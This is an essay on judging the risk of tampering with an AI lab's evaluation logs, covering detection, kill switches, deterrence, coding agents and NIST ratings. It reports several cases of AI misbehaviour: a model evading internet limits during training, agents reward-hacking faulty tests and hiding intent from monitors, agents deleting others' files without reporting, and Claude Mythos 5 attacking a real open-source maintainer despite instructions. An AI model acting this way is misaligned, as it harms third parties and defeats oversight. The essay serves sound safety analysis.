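An alert can fail to produce a response even when someone reads it promptly. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the company's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically at that point, but it continued. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company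 as reporting "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Someone ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Reaction took roughly ten times as long as detection, and most of that time was spent deciding what to do.

A lab can shorten such decisions by setting a deadline and a default action for when it passes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the month before, does this for the highest-priority alerts. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the September alert had the highest priority, the teams missed this deadline by about two hours, so a lab that adopts a similar rule should also test whether people follow it.

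### Timing each stage of the response

OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop a run. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Before a model produces output for a research job, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue, so the shutdown does not depend on the job's own code. If Control Room goes down, the models stop too. NDTV attributes the delay of up to 35 seconds to temporarily stored permissions, which OpenAI uses to handle the volume of requests.

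Few organisations publish a reaction time this exact, but it covers only the last stage. Diario TI points out that the company measures from when the order to stop arrives and does not say how long it takes to give that order after spotting a problem. With the September timings, a monitor that ordered the stop itself would have limited exposure to about 16 minutes. If staff had again taken two and a half hours to decide, the 35 seconds would have made almost no difference. A halt also cannot undo what has already happened, such as a message the model has sent to the outside chatbot.

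The illustrative lab should break down its 8 hours in the same way. It can time each stage using the alterations it plants to measure detection, by recording when each alteration was made, when the alert came, when a person first acted, and when the repair was finished. The lab should report the slowest response as well as the average, and should plant a few alterations on Friday afternoons. The slow cases matter for the first-use test because a response that usually takes 8 hours but sometimes takes 8 days will sometimes come too late.

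The lab could also have a failed check automatically block everyone from reading the log, so that a false entry could do no further harm during the 8 hours people spent correcting it. False alarms would block the log too, about once a month on the assumption above. A check that did not run should also block the log, because otherwise a tamperer could avoid the block by disabling the check.

### Recovering the records

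The response is complete only when the lab has corrected the log and dealt with everything that relied on the false entries. The lab first has to find out what changed. If a tamperer has recomputed the whole chain, the entire log is suspect at first, but the saved anchors can narrow the search. For example, the lab can start from Monday night's anchor and recompute the chain over Tuesday's entries alone. If the result matches Tuesday night's anchor, Tuesday's entries are intact, even if someone altered an entry from the week before.

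For the days that don't match, the lab needs a clean snapshot, a full copy of the log from before the tampering. It can check the snapshot by recomputing the chain and comparing the result with that date's anchor. The snapshots need as much protection as the anchors. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now delete backups from cloud storage so that victims cannot recover, and recommends storage that nobody can alter, with logins separate from the organisation's main accounts. Kutscher also warns that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, while one type of malware has gone undetected for nearly 400 days. A lab that deletes its snapshots after 90 days would have no clean copy to restore if it found an alteration after 122 days.

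Snapshots cannot repair a score that was false from the start, because every copy contains the same false score. If the lab has kept the model's raw outputs and trusts them, it can score them again within minutes. Otherwise, it has to rerun the evaluation with the same model version, questions and settings. The new score may still differ slightly, because language models usually generate text partly at random. If the rerun takes three days on a busy cluster, the longest exposure for tampering that the lab detects within a day rises from 32 hours to 104.

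The slowest part is often finding everything derived from the altered data. One false score can feed into an average, the average into a chart, and the chart into a decision about which model to develop. The lab can prepare by having every report and automated job save the log's position and fingerprint when it reads the log. In the earlier chain of three records, the genuine log ended with the fingerprint 90 and the forged one with 256, so a report marked "record 3: 256" needs correcting and one marked "record 3: 90" does not. Each job must recompute the fingerprint from the entries, because a careless tamperer might change a score and leave the old fingerprint beside it.

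This method finds only the uses that the lab's software records. If a researcher has copied the false score into a slide or told a colleague about it, the lab will have to ask people directly. Even after the lab has traced every use, it won't be able to undo some of the consequences. It can redraw a chart or repeat a training run, but it cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

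## Judging who might tamper and whether detection deters them

The daily check might reduce the 2 tampering events a year that the illustrative lab expects, but only by deterring people who know about the check and fear getting caught. It may deter a researcher who could lose a job over a false score, but it won't stop one from overwriting a file by accident.

### Cheats who weigh the odds

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) describes a "covert adversary", who is willing to cheat but weighs the gain against the risk of getting caught. The paper is about secure computation, in which parties who distrust one another calculate something together without revealing their private data. Older protocols mostly assumed either that everyone follows the rules, though they may snoop on what they receive, or that a cheat will stop at nothing. The first kind were fast but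 gave weak security, and the second were mostly too slow to use. Aumann and Lindell proposed the covert adversary as an alternative, and had in mind companies and politicians for whom getting caught would be too embarrassing, as well as candidates for president of the country club.

Aumann and Lindell guarantee that the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, a number between 0 and 1 called the deterrence factor. They point out that this "does not preclude successful cheating". With ε = 0.9, one attempt in ten may succeed, and the cheater may then learn everyone's private data or bias the result. An author who calls tampering "detectable" is offering the same kind of guarantee and should be just as open about its limits.

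Aumann and Lindell rejected two earlier definitions, for reasons that also apply to a lab estimating its detection rate. They first called an adversary covert if no efficient test could distinguish its messages from an honest party's, and promised security only against such adversaries. However, a test can exist without the honest parties having it, and if the protocol specified the test, a cheat could study it and evade it. The definition also offered no protection against someone willing to accept a one-in-a-million risk of detection. Such a person might read everybody's data every time.

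They then tried requiring the protocol to catch every cheating adversary with probability at least ε. This is impossible if the adversary behaves honestly 99% of the time, because there is nothing to catch in those runs. The final definition therefore relates detection to the amount of cheating. If an adversary's strategy can succeed with probability *p*, the honest parties catch it with probability at least ε × *p*, as Aumann and Lindell (2010) explain in the journal version. The illustrative lab should likewise count detections per tampering event, because if a researcher tampers once a year, nearly all of the year's 365 checks have nothing new to find.

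The protocol achieves its ε by spot checks. One party prepares several encrypted copies of the calculation. The other opens all but one, chosen at random, to confirm that they are correct, and uses the copy that is left. Someone who corrupts a single copy escapes only if the other party happens to leave that one unopened, so two copies give ε = 1/2 and ten give ε = 9/10. The 2010 version also splits each bit of private input into *m* random shares, to block another way of cheating. With ℓ copies, its formula is

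ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1 − *m*))

Reaching 1/2 now takes three copies and three shares (2/3 × 3/4), and ten of each give just under 9/10.

The lab can use spot checks to look for false scores, which its hash chain never catches. If it reruns a random 10% of its evaluations, and a rerun always exposes a false score, then ε for false scores rises from 0 to 0.1.

### When cheating does not pay

Whether 0.1 is enough depends on what the tamperer could gain and lose. As a simplification, suppose that successful tampering is worth G, getting caught costs F, and staying honest is worth 0. An attempt succeeds with probability 1 − ε and fails with probability ε, so on average it is worth (1 − ε)G − εF. Cheating does not pay if

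εF > (1 − ε)G

Dividing by ε gives the smallest penalty that would deter someone:

| Deterrence factor ε | F must exceed, if a caught tamperer gains nothing | F must exceed, if a caught tamperer keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9G | 10G |
| 0.25 | 3G | 4G |
| 0.5 | G | 2G |
| 0.9 | 0.11G | 1.11G |

*From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost* (Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen, 2009) describes a protocol that catches cheating with probability 1/4 (ε = 1/4) and needs roughly twice the resources of one that assumes everyone follows the rules. The extra resources could be worthwhile, but only where a cheat would lose more than three times as much by being caught as they would gain by succeeding.

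The last column of the table covers tamperers who profit even when the lab catches them. Aumann and Lindell's strictest definition rules this out because detection deters less when the cheater keeps the gain, but a lab can easily let it happen. For example, a researcher's inflated score might win a month of computing time, and the lab might find out only after the month is over. The researcher then incurs the penalty F but keeps the gain G, so the condition becomes εF > G. At ε = 0.9, the penalty has to be ten times as large as when a caught tamperer loses the gain. Finishing the response before first use therefore also helps deterrence, because it denies the tamperer the gain.

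Real people don't fit this model exactly. A researcher who believes the nightly check is broken will act as if ε were 0, whatever the lab has measured. Someone who is leaving next month has less to lose than someone hoping for promotion. Nobody can put an exact figure on embarrassment, so the lab should use the inequality only to judge whether a penalty is roughly large enough or far too small.

### Finding out who did it

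The lab can penalise tampering only if it knows who was responsible. If it detects 90% of events but can identify the culprit in only a third of those, the deterrence factor is effectively 0.3, and F must exceed 2.3G instead of 0.11G. Shared accounts cause this problem. If all twenty researchers log in as "eval", a failed check shows that an entry was changed, but any of the researchers or coding agents could have changed it.

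Even a known culprit may escape a penalty if nobody else believes the accusation. Asharov and Orlandi's *Calling out Cheaters* (2012) gives the example of Bob, who catches Alice cheating in a covert-security protocol but cannot prove it to a judge, because he could have forged the record of their exchange. If Alice is a powerful company and Bob is a private citizen, she may not care what he thinks. Asharov and Orlandi's protocol gives Bob a certificate that anyone can verify and nobody can forge against an honest party. It requires every party to have a registered signing key.

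Public proof raises F, so a smaller ε will do. Asharov and Orlandi write the condition as

ε > (U_c − U_h) / (U_c − U_f)

where the three payoffs are for cheating successfully (U_c), being honest (U_h) and getting caught (U_f). Replacing them with G, 0 and −F gives ε > G/(G + F), which is the earlier inequality rearranged. If private disapproval costs Alice as much as cheating would gain her, ε has to exceed 0.5. If a public scandal costs her nine times as much, anything above 0.1 is enough.

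Asharov and Orlandi show that signing every message isn't enough, because a cheat who sees which check is coming can quit before sending the incriminating message. Their protocol makes each party commit to its answers before learning what the other will check. The illustrative lab's reruns need the same protection. The lab should pick the sample only after researchers have logged their results, and treat a result that someone withdraws after selection as a failed check.

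To identify who tampered, the lab could give each researcher a personal key for signing log entries. Anyone who logged a false score would then have signed it, and anyone who edited a colleague's entry would be unable to produce the colleague's signature. The missing signature would reveal the edit but wouldn't identify who made it, so the lab would also need access records that the log's writers cannot change. Because a signature identifies only a key, a coding agent that runs under a researcher's login signs as the researcher. Each agent therefore needs its own account and a record of who started it.

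### Carelessness, ambition and outside attack

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* describes adversaries by their capability (skill and resources), intent, and targeting (how specifically they are after this organisation). Its intent scale includes how much an adversary minds detection. Vandals at the bottom of the scale don't care, while adversaries at the top, who are set on destroying a core function, care only if detection would stop them from finishing. The most determined adversary is therefore not the easiest to deter. For accidents, NIST instead considers how wide the effects could be.

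A careless colleague on the illustrative team has no G to weigh against F, so the prospect of detection doesn't deter them. Detection still limits the damage, and it works well here because someone who overwrites last week's entries by mistake won't recompute the chain to hide it. However, the chain won't reveal a mistyped score, which was wrong when it was first logged. Prevention is also easy. The logging tool could block edits to old entries and require confirmation when a score is far from earlier ones. Heavy penalties would probably delay the lab's response, because people who fear them are slower to admit mistakes.

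An ambitious insider who wants a better score for a favourite model best fits Aumann and Lindell's description of a covert adversary. But an insider who knows that the check misses false scores will log one, because no penalty can deter someone who has no chance of being caught (ε = 0).

Random reruns can fix this. Suppose the insider would lose five times as much from dismissal as they would gain from the false score. The lab then needs ε above 1/6, or about 17%. Rerunning one evaluation in five falls short if normal variation between runs hides a fifth of the false scores, because ε is then only 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. Rerunning one in four would raise it to 20%.

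NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for an adversary's response to controls, which can be a change in timing, target, resources or method. In the illustrative log example, an insider could alter an entry before the midnight anchor, edit the scoring script instead of the log, persuade an administrator to help, or log a false score in the first place.

This can make a control look more successful than it is. The lab starts with 1.8 detectable events a year and 0.2 undetectable ones. Suppose the check deters half of the detectable tampering:

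| | Detected per year | Undetected per year | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone reacts to the check | 1.8 | 0.2 | 90% |
| Deterred tamperers give up | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Deterred tamperers switch to false scores | 0.9 | 1.1 | 45% |

The number of failed checks halves in both of the lower rows, so the lab cannot tell from its alerts whether tampering has declined or moved to where the checks miss it. It would need the reruns to find out.

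An outside intruder may face almost no penalty if the police cannot reach them. With F at a tenth of G, even ε = 0.9 is slightly too low to deter them. Some intruders still have something to lose. A spy who wants to keep reading unreleased scores has a reason not to alter the log, because doing so risks that access. An extortionist, by contrast, wants the lab to notice. The lab should rely on stronger logins, fewer accounts with write access and backups that those accounts cannot reach to protect against intruders. It should also investigate before accusing anyone, because a change made with a stolen password appears under a researcher's name.

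### Coding agents

It is hard to say what F would be for an AI agent. An agent has no salary to lose, and its session ends with its task. *Financially Backed Covert Security* (Faust, Hazay and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem with people on the internet, who can escape a bad reputation by creating a new identity. It proposes collecting a deposit from each party beforehand and destroying the cheater's deposit. That doesn't work for an agent with no money of its own, although the lab could hold the researcher who started the agent responsible.

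*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best available evidence on how agents react to a penalty. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session that submitted work as one agent. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to edit the tests or write code that treated the test inputs specially, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

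In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic label marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

One experiment comes close to testing deterrence. Vaid showed some agents an accepted cheat followed by a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. This cut copying substantially, from 96% to 68%, but most agents still broke the rule after reading about the penalty. The line also made clear that the cheat was unacceptable, which may explain more of the drop than anything like fear of a penalty.

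Rejecting the cheats did not stop agents from copying them either. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats in the record, nearly all labeled "rejected", and 59 of the 172 agents (34%) cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that any visible cheat also gives them a method, because it shows them code that passes where every honest attempt has failed.

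This creates a difficulty for the illustrative lab, whose coding agents can presumably read the log as well as write to it. The lab corrects a bad entry by adding a new one, so the bad entry remains visible. The lab could keep the full log for investigators and give agents a copy without the rejected entries. That seems sensible, though Vaid leaves open whether removing a rejected cheat stops it from spreading.

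Warnings worked better if they came early. When the record carried no labels, a chat message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. In a separate experiment, 82% of warned agents cheated if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label. An altered entry on the illustrative log can pass as genuine for up to 32 hours, so a warning that arrives with the lab's response may come too late to stop other agents from copying the tampering.

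Fourteen of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Other models behaved differently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model copies cheats more often may depend on the task.

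Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a company that tests AI safety, covers more models. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates that include these:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
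| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. The estimates are rough (the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%) and depend on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11% and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

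Cheating on tasks is only a proxy for tampering with records. Some of Gray Swan's scenarios resemble tampering. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. But many ways of cheating on a task don't alter existing records, and routine logging may offer an agent no shortcut. If the illustrative lab's agents carried out 1,000 tasks a year, Gray Swan's rates would imply between 8 and 628 cheats, depending on the model. The lab shouldn't replace its estimate of 2 tampering events with any of these figures, but it should revisit the estimate whenever it changes models.

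The easiest safeguard is to remove the agents' permission to change old entries. The lab hesitated to restrict its researchers because they might switch to private spreadsheets, but that concern is much weaker for software agents.

The lab can also measure tampering directly. It could give agents a copy of the log in which fifty old entries make a script crash, ask them to get the script running, and forbid them to edit the log. It would tell the agents about the nightly check in only half of the runs. The lab would need about 430 runs of each version to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% tampering rate from a 5% rate.

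The lab should count edits by comparing each copy with the original, not with the hash check, because an agent that knows about the check may hide its edits instead of stopping. Training can teach agents to hide misbehaviour in this way. Vaid cites research in which developers trained agents with a monitor that penalised cheating, and under heavy training the agents kept cheating but left the intent out of their written reasoning.

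## Checking that the lab really is low-stakes

The one-line entry ends with "acceptable for lab", which describes how the team intends to use the system. A reviewer cannot check that intention, but can check the facts that determine how much harm tampering can do, such as whether anyone outside the team reads the results or whether a stolen login would give access to anything else. Some of these facts may have changed since someone first called the system a lab.

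The table lists six facts to check, with invented findings for the illustrative log.

| Question | How to check | Finding on the illustrative log |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the outputs go? | List every account and job that read the log in the past 90 days | Only to the team, apart from a dashboard belonging to a product group |
| Who relies on them? | Ask each reader what they would do differently if a result were wrong | The team chooses its next experiments; the product group is planning a launch |
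| Can people undo the harm? | Write down how to reverse each decision, and try it once | Mostly: a wrongly chosen experiment wastes about a week of computing time |
| What can the system reach? | Try outside connections from the cluster, and list what each stored credential opens | No internet access, but one coding agent's credential also opens the company's main code store |
| What data does it hold? | Read a random sample of entries | Scores and test questions, with no personal data |
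| Do its outputs train or select other systems? | Search training and model-selection jobs for the log's location | None do at present |

The illustrative lab has two problems to fix before it can call the log low-stakes. The product group uses the scores, so the lab can either ask it to stop or count a bad launch among the possible harms. The lab should also replace the agent's credential with one that opens only the log. Suppose the lab replaces the credential and the product group agrees to stop using the scores.

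### Conditions that make harm more or less likely

NIST uses the term "predisposing condition" for a feature of an organisation, a system or its surroundings that makes a threat event, once it has started, more or less likely to cause harm. A building's location in a flood-prone region makes harm more likely. NIST's example of a condition that makes it less likely is a stand-alone system with no outside network connection, which is less exposed to attacks over a network.

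That example is close to what many people picture as a "lab", but it covers only network attacks. Tampering with the illustrative log would most likely come from the twenty researchers and several coding agents that already have write access, so disconnecting the cluster from the internet leaves most of the risk in place.

A predisposing condition also changes how likely harm is, without necessarily changing how bad it would be. NIST estimates the likelihood that an event will happen separately from the likelihood that it will then do harm. Suppose the illustrative team never uses half of its logged results. If tampering struck entries at random, one of the 2 expected events a year would hit an unused result, and the other would do as much damage as before. An ambitious researcher, however, will alter a result that people care about. The size of the harm depends on other facts, such as whether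 the team is choosing next week's experiment or releasing a model. An author who writes "lab" should specify whether it lowers the likelihood of harm, the impact, or both, because the rating depends on both.

### Following a result out of the log

Access records show who read the log, but they miss anyone who got a result second-hand. To find those people, the lab could log a dummy evaluation of a model with a distinctive made-up name, wait a month, and search the company's documents and chat channels for the name. It could also take ten real results from last quarter and ask where each one ended up. If one appears in a slide for the board, the board relies on the log even though no board member has an account on the cluster.

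Guidance for research computing also starts with these people. *Open Science Cyber Risk Profile* (Peisert, Welch and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the US National Science Foundation's cybersecurity centre, Trusted CI, takes lead scientists and their IT staff through an assessment. They first list the project's stakeholders, including outside users and any human subjects, then its assets, such as data, instruments, software and staff. For each asset, they work out what could go wrong and how that would affect the research.

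The guide's worked example is a small project with two telescopes and unpublished data on near-Earth objects. The imaginary team worries most about losing the data, which it assumes it could never collect again, and almost as much about corruption. It would prefer to keep the data private but could tolerate exposure. A security specialist from a bank might have put exposure first, so it helps to have the scientists do the ranking. The guide leaves out likelihood, so a lab cannot get a risk rating directly from it.

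For the illustrative log, the equivalent list might include wrong conclusions, wasted computing time and lost trust in the team's published work. Trust is the hardest of these to repair, because readers who learn of one false score may doubt the others.

The lab needs to search separately for outputs that train or select other systems, because people may never look at them. Suppose a job compares ten versions of a model and continues training the one with the highest logged score. If a coding agent changes one version's score from 62 to 82, the job will probably select that version, and every later model will descend from it. Correcting the log afterwards would not change those models. The lab would have to return to the ten versions, if it still had them, and repeat all the training since.

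Training on the log's contents could be worse. If a team saves model answers alongside their scores and later trains on the best-scoring answers, someone who alters a score also alters what the next model learns. In an experiment by Balcells Obeso and colleagues, training data passed a screen and still made a small model misaligned, which suggests the team might not notice. A log used in either way is part of the process that produces models, and the author should rate it as such, whatever the team calls it.

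### What the system can reach

A lab's logins can give access to other systems even if its outputs stay inside the team. In late November 2023, the Russian state-sponsored group Midnight Blizzard broke into what Microsoft (2024) describes as "a legacy non-production test tenant account". A tenant is an organisation's own area within a cloud service. The intruders used the account's permissions to get into a very small percentage of Microsoft's corporate email accounts. TechTarget's *Microsoft* (2024) notes that these included senior leaders' accounts. Microsoft detected the attack on January 12, 2024, about seven weeks after it began.

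The test account had no multifactor authentication, according to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024), so a guessed password was enough to get in. People often skip this protection on test systems. The more serious mistake was giving the account elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment, as reported by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The label "non-production" was accurate about the account's purpose but didn't indicate what it could access. This case involved reading email rather than altering records, but similar permissions could let a tamperer move from a lab log to something more valuable. A list of what each credential can access would have exposed the problem.

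Research clusters are prone to this because institutions share them. Peisert and colleagues describe intruders who broke into a computing cluster at one university, captured logins there, and used them to enter clusters at two other universities. Machines were out of use for days at a time. The intruders then got back into some of the machines because a few privileged users had not changed their passwords.

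A lab should test its isolation instead of relying on a network diagram. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and the fourth case, from January 2026, was discovered only in August. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

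An author could in good faith have listed "no external connectivity" as a predisposing condition for those tests, and the rating would have been wrong. The illustrative lab can have each job try to connect to an outside address before it starts, and stop if the connection succeeds. A failed connection is weaker evidence than a successful one because another route may be open, so the lab should also try the routes its software uses, such as its package download server.

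Sometimes a lab is connected to the internet deliberately. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among that model's 43.

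In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The unsanctioned behaviour began on July 25, and general security monitoring detected unusual traffic three days later. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

No agent tried to break out of the test machines into AISI's other systems, and AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. A reviewer who asked only whether the agents could escape would therefore have passed the setup. AISI had accepted the trade-off of allowing internet access with earlier, weaker models, and it now requires a specific justification for it.

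A lab may not be able to rely on the agent to recognise where the test ends and stop there. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, though when asked directly it usually said that this would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

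Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in Anthropic's separate analysis, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, so choosing a better-behaved model is not enough. The illustrative lab should therefore count its coding agents' permissions, not their instructions, as a boundary.

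The lab also needs to check what data is on the system. People and agents paste things into logs, so a random sample of entries may turn up passwords or customer records that nobody meant to store there. Anyone who can read the log can use a password in it to access whatever it protects. Changing records about real people could directly harm them, while changing a benchmark score would not.

### When the record is the product

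Research may be high-stakes, because a research group produces little except its records and the conclusions it draws from them. Tampering with the log damages that output, whereas a shop with a corrupted sales ledger still has goods to sell. Science Node, an online science magazine, warns that compromised data integrity puts "the entire scientific edifice at risk". Berkeley Lab's *Securing Scientific Computing Integrity* quotes a workshop report saying that if taxpayers fund basic science, they need to be able to trust the results.

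The incidents that Peisert and colleagues collected support this. Ransomware hit COVID-19 research at the University of California, San Francisco, which paid $1.14 million. In another lab, every member could write to a shared drive, so one member's infected laptop encrypted all the research files on the drive. That lab restored a backup but lost whatever its members had created since.

The usual reply is that researchers can correct errors by repeating the work, so a false score does lasting damage only if nobody repeats the measurement in time. The illustrative lab can do this more easily than most scientists, because it can rerun an evaluation tomorrow for the price of the computing time. This reply is probably sufficient for an ordinary score used for an ordinary decision.

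Detecting tampering is not enough if the work cannot be repeated. In 2017, an attack hit the University of Western Australia's Zadko telescope just as signs of a neutron star merger appeared, and no one can make that merger happen again. An AI evaluation may also be impossible to repeat, either because the provider has withdrawn the model or because the evaluation measured people's first reactions to it.

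Someone also needs a reason to repeat the work. When the illustrative check misses tampering, as it does 10% of the time, nobody has a reason to rerun the evaluation. Rerunning a random tenth of all evaluations would still leave nine in ten of the false scores without a rerun. In published science, outsiders may eventually catch what the original team missed, but they cannot test an unreleased model.

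A rerun can also repeat the fault. If someone has altered the scoring script, running it again produces the same false score. Peisert and colleagues describe an accidental case, in which a cosmic ray flips one bit in sensor data as a lab's computer takes it in. The lab has not yet backed up the data, so it has no other copy to compare it with.

Chance limits what a rerun can show, too. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the model has a 62% chance of answering each one correctly. The standard deviation of a single score is √(100 × 0.62 × 0.38), or about 4.9 points. For the difference between two scores it is √2 times as large, about 6.9 points, so two honest runs could easily differ by 13 points. A rerun would usually expose a change from 62 to 82, but it would usually miss a change from 62 to 70. With 1,000 questions the margin shrinks to about 4 points. (Real models tend to vary less than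 this, since they get some questions right every time.)

The example lab can use reruns to justify a lower impact rating for most of its log, but it should list the results it could not repeat. It can keep write-once copies of those results where the log's writers cannot reach them, and rate the risk of tampering with those results separately.

### Legal duties on internal use

A system used only inside a company can still be regulated if the company develops the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Each must publish and follow a framework that addresses catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around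 oversight. The framework must also explain how the developer protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders.

These developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. A catastrophic risk involves harm on the scale of, for example, an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. One wrong score in a log falls far short of that, but the assessment may depend on evaluation scores. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that had knowingly accepted the risk of undetected tampering in the underlying log might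 find it harder to argue that its statements were reasonable.

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also describes an exemption for some purely internal uses, but not for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Providers of such models must meet duties under the Act, and can show that they do by following the voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter covers a model's whole life, including development before release. Signatories tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The chapter's security measures include checking training data for signs of tampering.

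Neither SB 53 nor the code sets a specific rule for evaluation logs, and a typical university group falls outside both. If the illustrative lab belongs to a developer that either one covers, it should ask whoever writes the developer's reports to regulators which scores go into them. People outside the lab read those scores, even if nobody outside ever uses the model.

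## Turning the findings into a rating

The illustrative lab now knows what its daily check catches, how fast the lab responds, who might tamper and who relies on the log. It still needs a fixed procedure for turning those findings into a rating such as "Low". NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* offers one with five steps. The lab rates how likely someone is to start tampering and how likely the tampering would then be to cause harm, combines the two into an overall likelihood, rates the size of the harm, and combines that rating with the overall likelihood to get the risk.

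The guide dates from 2012, when it replaced NIST's *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (2002). It still appears to be the current edition, since NIST's list of risk-management publications includes 2025 drafts of other documents but no second revision of this one. NIST offers the guide's scales as examples for organisations to adapt, so an author who changes them should attach the changed version.

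### NIST's five steps

Every input takes one of five values, from Very Low to Very High. The first rating is for the log without the hash chain, the anchor or the daily check.

NIST has two scales for the likelihood that tampering begins. The scale for accidents is based on frequency, with 1 to 10 events a year rated Moderate, 10 to 100 rated High, and less than one a year but more than one in ten years rated Low. The scale for deliberate acts uses descriptions instead of numbers, and Moderate means that the adversary is "somewhat likely" to act. The lab expects 2 events a year, so it chooses Moderate. An empty incident file would not justify a lower value, because a lab that never checked its log would have an empty file however much tampering there was. *Assess the likelihood of risks happening*, New Zealand government guidance on Digital.govt.nz, also warns that missing data on frequency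 does not mean low likelihood.

The second input is the likelihood that tampering does harm once it happens, regardless of how bad the harm is. Without a check, a false entry would normally go unnoticed until the team used it. The lab assumes that 90% of tampering events would do some harm without a check, which fits High ("highly likely").

FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*, from the organisation behind the FAIR method, explains the combination of these two inputs with attacks that flood a website with traffic. One input is how likely attacks are, and the other is the probability that an attack takes the site down. NIST combines them in a table:

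| Likelihood that the event begins | Harm Very High | Harm High | Harm Moderate | Harm Low | Harm Very Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | Very High | Very High | High | Moderate | Low |
| High | Very High | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Low | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low | Very Low |
| Very Low | Low | Low | Low | Very Low | Very Low |

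For the log, Moderate and High give an overall likelihood of Moderate.

The fourth step rates impact. On NIST's scale, a Low impact leaves the organisation able to do its main work but "noticeably" less effectively, a Moderate impact makes it "significantly" less effective, and a High impact stops some of that work. The lab chooses Moderate. A wrongly chosen experiment wastes about a week of computing time, which by itself seems Low, but a false score that nobody notices could misdirect the team for months and damage trust in its published results.

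A second table turns overall likelihood and impact into risk:

| Overall likelihood | Impact Very High | Impact High | Impact Moderate | Impact Low | Impact Very Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | Very High | High | Moderate | Low | Very Low |
| High | Very High | High | Moderate | Low | Very Low |
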